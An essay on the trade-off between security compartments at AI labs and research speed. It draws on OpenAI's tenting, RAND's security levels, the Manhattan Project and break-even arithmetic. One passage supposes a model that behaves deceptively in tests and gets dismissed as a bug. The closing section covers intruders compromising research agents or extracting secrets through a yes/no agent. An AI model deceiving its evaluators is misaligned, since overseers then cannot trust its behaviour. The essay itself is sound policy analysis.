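Nobody can count the ideas lost because two researchers never met, but the errors missed because fewer people read a result are a little easier to reason about. If each reader has an independent 5 per cent chance of spotting a flaw, eight readers will catch it 34 per cent of the time and 60 readers will catch it 95 per cent of the time. The real gap is probably wider, because eight people on the same team tend to share assumptions.

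Restrictions also affect who is willing or allowed to work at a lab. In 1970 a Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board's Task Force on Secrecy, reported that laboratories doing highly classified work were finding it harder to recruit the best people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for a lab at ISL4 to restrict foreign travel, require staff to report relationships, review what they publish and screen them as they leave the building. ISL5 adds security clearances or an equivalent, and the US government normally clears only citizens. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 about 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American institutions came from China, slightly more than from the United States.

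In June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from the company's two newest models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The Information reported that the order raised concern at OpenAI and elsewhere about a crackdown on foreign AI talent. Nationality is a poor substitute for need to know, because such a rule excludes a foreign engineer who helped train the model and admits a citizen who has no work to do on it.

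### What OpenAI's staff and RAND's experts report

No AI lab seems to have published a figure for how much compartments slow its research, although Anthropic has run workloads in its prototype isolated environments to find out. The best public evidence is a July 2025 Financial Times article about OpenAI's "information tenting". The article relied on unnamed people close to the company.

OpenAI had been tightening security since 2024 and sped up the work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* adds that OpenAI described the changes as part of a broader investment, not a response to any one incident.

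*OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) reports that tenting, OpenAI's practice of restricting a project to admitted staff, allegedly made work between teams harder and slowed development. One tented project became o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. According to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, only people admitted to that project could discuss it in shared office space. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing". The same person, quoted in the SiliconANGLE article, said that OpenAI later began giving more people access to only the parts they needed.

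The complaint describes a security problem as well as a loss of speed. If a tent holds ten secrets and an engineer needs one of them, an all-or-nothing rule forces the lab either to stop her work or to expose the other nine through her account. Smaller tents can therefore be both faster and safer than one big one, if somebody keeps the access lists up to date.

OpenAI released an early version of o1 in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released a comparable model. Tenting didn't stop OpenAI from releasing first, but nobody knows whether it would have finished sooner without tenting.

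The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted generally agreed that strict measures were necessary for security and would be expensive, whether they wanted the measures or stressed the expense. They disagreed about whether the benefits justified the costs for a particular organisation. Opinion on physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms split partly by professional background. Some cybersecurity specialists doubted that these were worth the money, while most former intelligence staff thought them essential against states.

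The RAND team expects ISL1 and ISL2 to place little burden on a lab, and ISL3 to impose noticeable constraints that defence contractors already work under. It calls ISL4 and ISL5 a fundamentally different way of operating. At ISL5, the lab can't make exceptions even when critical systems are down. The team judged how hard each level would be but didn't estimate how many months of research a lab would lose.

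### The Manhattan Project's open laboratory

Leslie Groves, the general who ran the American project to build an atomic bomb, called compartments "the very heart of security" in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962). He also thought they made the work more efficient, because scientists kept to their own tasks instead of following their curiosity.

The physicist Leo Szilard, by contrast, told Congress in 1945 that compartments had delayed the bomb by about 18 months, because people in different groups each held part of the evidence that industry could separate enough uranium-235 for a weapon. He wasn't a neutral witness, since he had quarrelled with Groves for years and Groves had once tried to have him interned. His figure also can't be tested, because nobody can rerun the project without compartments.

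A delay in combining uranium enrichment methods is better documented. Philip Abelson was developing a method called thermal diffusion for the Navy, largely cut off from the Army's project. In 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, realised that Abelson's method could supply partly enriched uranium to the Army's main plant. Groves ordered a thermal diffusion plant within weeks and later said he greatly regretted not thinking of the combination earlier. Secrecy was only part of the cause. Advisers to the Army's project had already looked at the method, but they had asked whether it could do all the enrichment alone.

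Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to let the scientists at Los Alamos talk across groups and hold a regular colloquium. Guards, fences and mail censors separated the site from the outside, so it worked as one large compartment.

Even at Los Alamos, the young soldiers who ran the calculating machines had no idea what the numbers were for, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled in his lecture *Los Alamos from Below*. They finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they finished nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate. They began working at night and invented better procedures. Feynman had also taken charge of the group at about that time, so the explanation can't account for all of the speedup, but the story suggests that people who don't know the purpose of their work can't improve it much.

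#### Fuchs and Hall

The openness also helped Soviet spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team in 1944, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who was still in his teens when he first contacted Soviet intelligence, independently gave it information about the same design. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy. The historian David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies, so the spying may have shortened the United States' lead by two or three years.

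Stricter compartments might not have protected much of what Fuchs and Hall passed to Moscow. Both worked on implosion, the technique at the centre of the plutonium bomb, so a need-to-know rule would still have given them access to the most important secret. Compartments would have done more to limit what they learned about other groups' work. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos who also spied for Moscow, had a narrower job and handed over much cruder sketches.

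Szilard's 18 months and Holloway's two or three years shouldn't be weighed against each other, because they measure different things. Szilard was worried about a delay in the middle of a war, when many people were dying each month, and Holloway was estimating how long an American monopoly would have lasted in peacetime.

#### Secret patents

Daniel Gross, an economist, studied a much larger set of secrets in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019). During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered the inventors behind about 11,000 patent applications to keep their inventions secret, and it lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. Gross compared these inventions with similar ones that had stayed open. He also compared companies' patenting before and after the orders, in heavily and lightly affected fields.

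He found that companies moved their inventive work away from the affected fields and that the shift lasted for many years after the orders ended. Secrecy also held back commercial use of the hidden inventions and later inventions that built on them. But the orders do seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, as intended.

This study is the strongest statistical evidence here, because it covers thousands of inventions and the orders came from outside the companies. But it is about hiding inventions from everyone else, which AI labs already do with their best methods. Some companies may also have left a field because they couldn't get a patent, rather than because they lacked other people's ideas. The study supports the view that secrecy reduces follow-on work, but a lab can't use it to estimate how much it would lose by dividing 1,000 researchers into ten groups.

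### Safety problems that outsiders would have caught

Feynman's lecture also describes a near-disaster at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium. Army officers there knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and kept that much from collecting in one place. They didn't know that water slows neutrons, which lets a much smaller amount in solution start a chain reaction. Such a reaction wouldn't explode like a bomb, but the radiation could kill everyone nearby.

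Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, saw how the workers handled the solutions and recognised the danger. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain it. The Army had not wanted the plant's staff to know how neutrons behave, but Feynman replied that Los Alamos couldn't take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff knew. The Army relented, and the plant's engineers redesigned the plant to prevent an accident.

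An AI lab could make the same kind of mistake. A team inside a compartment might see its model behave deceptively in a few tests and treat this as a bug, while a safety researcher outside has seen the same pattern in another model and knows it gets worse with further training. The people inside also have the most to gain if the project ships on time.

A lab could remedy this by admitting safety reviewers to every compartment, but each reviewer would then have the reach that Ames had. Suppose each reviewer has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a year. Three reviewers who can read all ten compartments give an intruder about a 3 per cent chance of getting everything. If each compartment has two separate reviewers instead, the chance of losing all ten compartments through them is negligible, but the lab needs 20 reviewers, and none of them would notice a pattern that appears in two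 compartments. The lab could let them compare descriptions of a model's behaviour without describing how anyone trained it, since the fact that a model was deceptive in a test is rarely a trade secret.

Staff also need a way to report problems when their managers don't act. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protection for whistleblowers at ISL2, before the lab has any formal compartments. At ISL4 they add compulsory holidays and job rotation, so that a colleague regularly takes over each person's work and may notice something odd. These measures are meant to catch spies,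 but they would also catch honest mistakes.

Knowing about a breach let an OpenAI employee argue for better security. The company told its staff in April 2023 that a hacker had got in, but it didn't tell the public or the FBI. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then wrote to the board that OpenAI wasn't doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him the following spring. It said the memo wasn't the reason, and The Information reported that the company had accused him of leaking.

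### Is a stolen lead worth more than lost months?

Aschenbrenner made the fullest case for strict security at AI labs in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay he published after leaving OpenAI. He expected Chinese intelligence to steal the labs' most important methods within a year or two unless security improved drastically. He argued that even if security slowed research by 10 per cent, the United States would be better off keeping a lead built at 90 per cent of full speed than losing its entire lead to theft. He used the 10 per cent figure as an illustration and did not measure the slowdown.

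The case for openness is that secrets leak or become outdated anyway, so a lab's advantage comes from finding new ones quickly. The Task Force on Secrecy thought in 1970 that technical secrets were unlikely to last five years and might well last only one, partly because other people would discover the same things independently. Secrets about AI methods may not last even that long. If an idea will leak or become outdated in three months, a lab that spends six months setting up protections for it has wasted its effort.

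A persistent intruder weakens the argument for speed. If someone copies a lab's new methods every week and a rival needs three months to put them to use, the lab is about three months ahead. If the lab doubles its speed, the stolen methods also improve twice as fast, and the lab is still about three months ahead. Speed builds a longer lead only against competitors who have to do their own research. But if nobody is stealing, compartments only slow the lab down.

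A break-even calculation makes the disagreement more precise. A 10 per cent slowdown over two years costs 2.4 months of progress. Let *p* be the chance that an intruder gets in and stays, *V* the months of lead that the lab would then lose without compartments, and *r* the fraction of that loss that compartments prevent. The slowdown pays only if

*p* × *r* × *V* > 2.4.

The table gives the smallest *V*, in months, at which it breaks even.

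| Chance of a persistent intruder | Compartments prevent 25% of the loss | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32 | 16 | 11 |
| 60% | 16 | 8 | 5.3 |
| 90% | 11 | 5.3 | 3.6 |

The middle column is close to the earlier ten-compartment example with expulsion, where compartments roughly halved the loss. Without expulsion, compartments prevented only about 15 per cent of the loss. At that rate, and with a 60 per cent chance of an intruder, the lab would need about 27 months of lead at stake to justify the slowdown. A lab that can't detect or remove intruders probably shouldn't accept a large loss of speed to compartmentalize.

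A lab can't lose more lead than it has. If its lead is four months, like the gap between o1 and DeepSeek's model, then compartments that prevent half of the loss save only 1.8 months on average, even if the chance of an intruder is 90 per cent. Over two years, that would justify a slowdown of up to 7.5 per cent, but not 10.

The calculation treats every month as equally valuable and every secret as a way for a rival to catch up. If a stolen method would help someone build a weapon, a government may want to prevent the theft even if doing so loses the lab more months than it saves. At the rate of algorithmic progress cited earlier, a lab that falls 2.4 months behind needs about 23 per cent more computing to get the same result, which a rich lab might simply pay for.

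The answer also depends on whose lead is being measured. A company that slows down alone loses 2.4 months to domestic competitors who may not be stealing anything, while the whole country benefits from keeping the company's methods from a foreign state. Aschenbrenner called this a tragedy of the commons. Dario Amodei of Anthropic seems to have had something similar in mind on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, when he said that leaks of competitors' designs helped Anthropic in a narrow sense but weren't good for anyone in the long run. A common standard would remove much of the disadvantage, as long as labs in other countries don't gain more from the delay than they would have from theft.

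### Which measures cost little?

Some measures that limit an intruder hardly affect researchers. If a lab removes permissions that nobody has used for three months, someone will occasionally have to request access again. Outbound limits on servers that hold weights rarely interfere with writing code, and hardened interfaces let most people use a model without being able to copy it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also point out that a lab can choose different security levels for different assets, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

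The shared administrative systems are also worth separating early. In the earlier model, halving the chance that an intruder starts there helped about as much as halving the crossing rate, and it would take much less research time. Separate administrator accounts, backups and build systems mostly require money and infrastructure staff's time, while stricter separation between projects takes researchers' time every day.

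The lab can then keep strict compartments for the few methods whose loss would do the most harm. They will slow research least where one team can do the whole job. Lockheed's Skunk Works, a small, secretive aircraft division, flew the first F-117 stealth fighter in 1981, less than three years after it got the contract. Its engineers hid the aircraft from the rest of the world but worked closely with one another. Training a frontier model takes many more people, and the methods in it depend on each other, so a lab can run only some of its projects this way.

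The most burdensome measures are those that change how everyone lives and works, such as bans on remote work, limits on travel and separate buildings. They also take years to set up. A lab that may need them can plan the buildings and vetting early without yet imposing the daily restrictions.

### Do restrictions on AI agents change the sum?

Some restrictions slow research more when a lab uses AI agents. Suppose AI makes a lab's research 1.5 times as fast. If confining agents to narrow tasks removes a fifth of that gain, the lab works at 1.4 times its unaided speed, which is about 7 per cent slower and loses it 1.6 months over two years. If the lab bans agents altogether, it loses a third of its speed, or eight months over the same period. ISL4 bans AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. A developer with its own models can host them inside each compartment, but a smaller company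 that rents its assistants would have to give up much more.

Agents could also let a lab restrict people's access with less loss of research speed. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, predicts that about 2,000 employees of the leading American lab will have access to a significant part of its newest secrets through 2026. He predicts that this number will fall to 200 and then to about 100 during 2027, partly because AI will do more of the research and the lab will need fewer informed people. If 1 per cent of those with access are spies, which is the forecast's peak rate, the expected number of spies falls from 20 to one.

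Dean based these numbers on judgement, informed in places by polls of security professionals, and they apply to a scenario in which the US government helps secure the lab. The saving is also real only if the agents that replace the excluded staff are themselves confined to compartments. If 100 people direct agents that can read everything, an intruder who compromises one of those agents can read everything too.

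An agent might even reduce the progress lost when related ideas stay in separate compartments. A lab could let one isolated agent read two compartments and answer only yes or no when a researcher asks whether the other team has relevant results. A yes would start a normal request for access. At one bit per answer and 20 questions a day, an intruder using the researcher's account would need almost five years to extract as much data as a page of notes.

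But an intruder could get the information they need from the agent without asking for the page. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one possibility from about a million, which may be enough to identify the training setting that makes a method work. The lab would have to restrict the agent to general questions about topics, log every question and have someone look for researchers who keep asking about the same method. It would also have to protect the agent as carefully as it protects its identity server.
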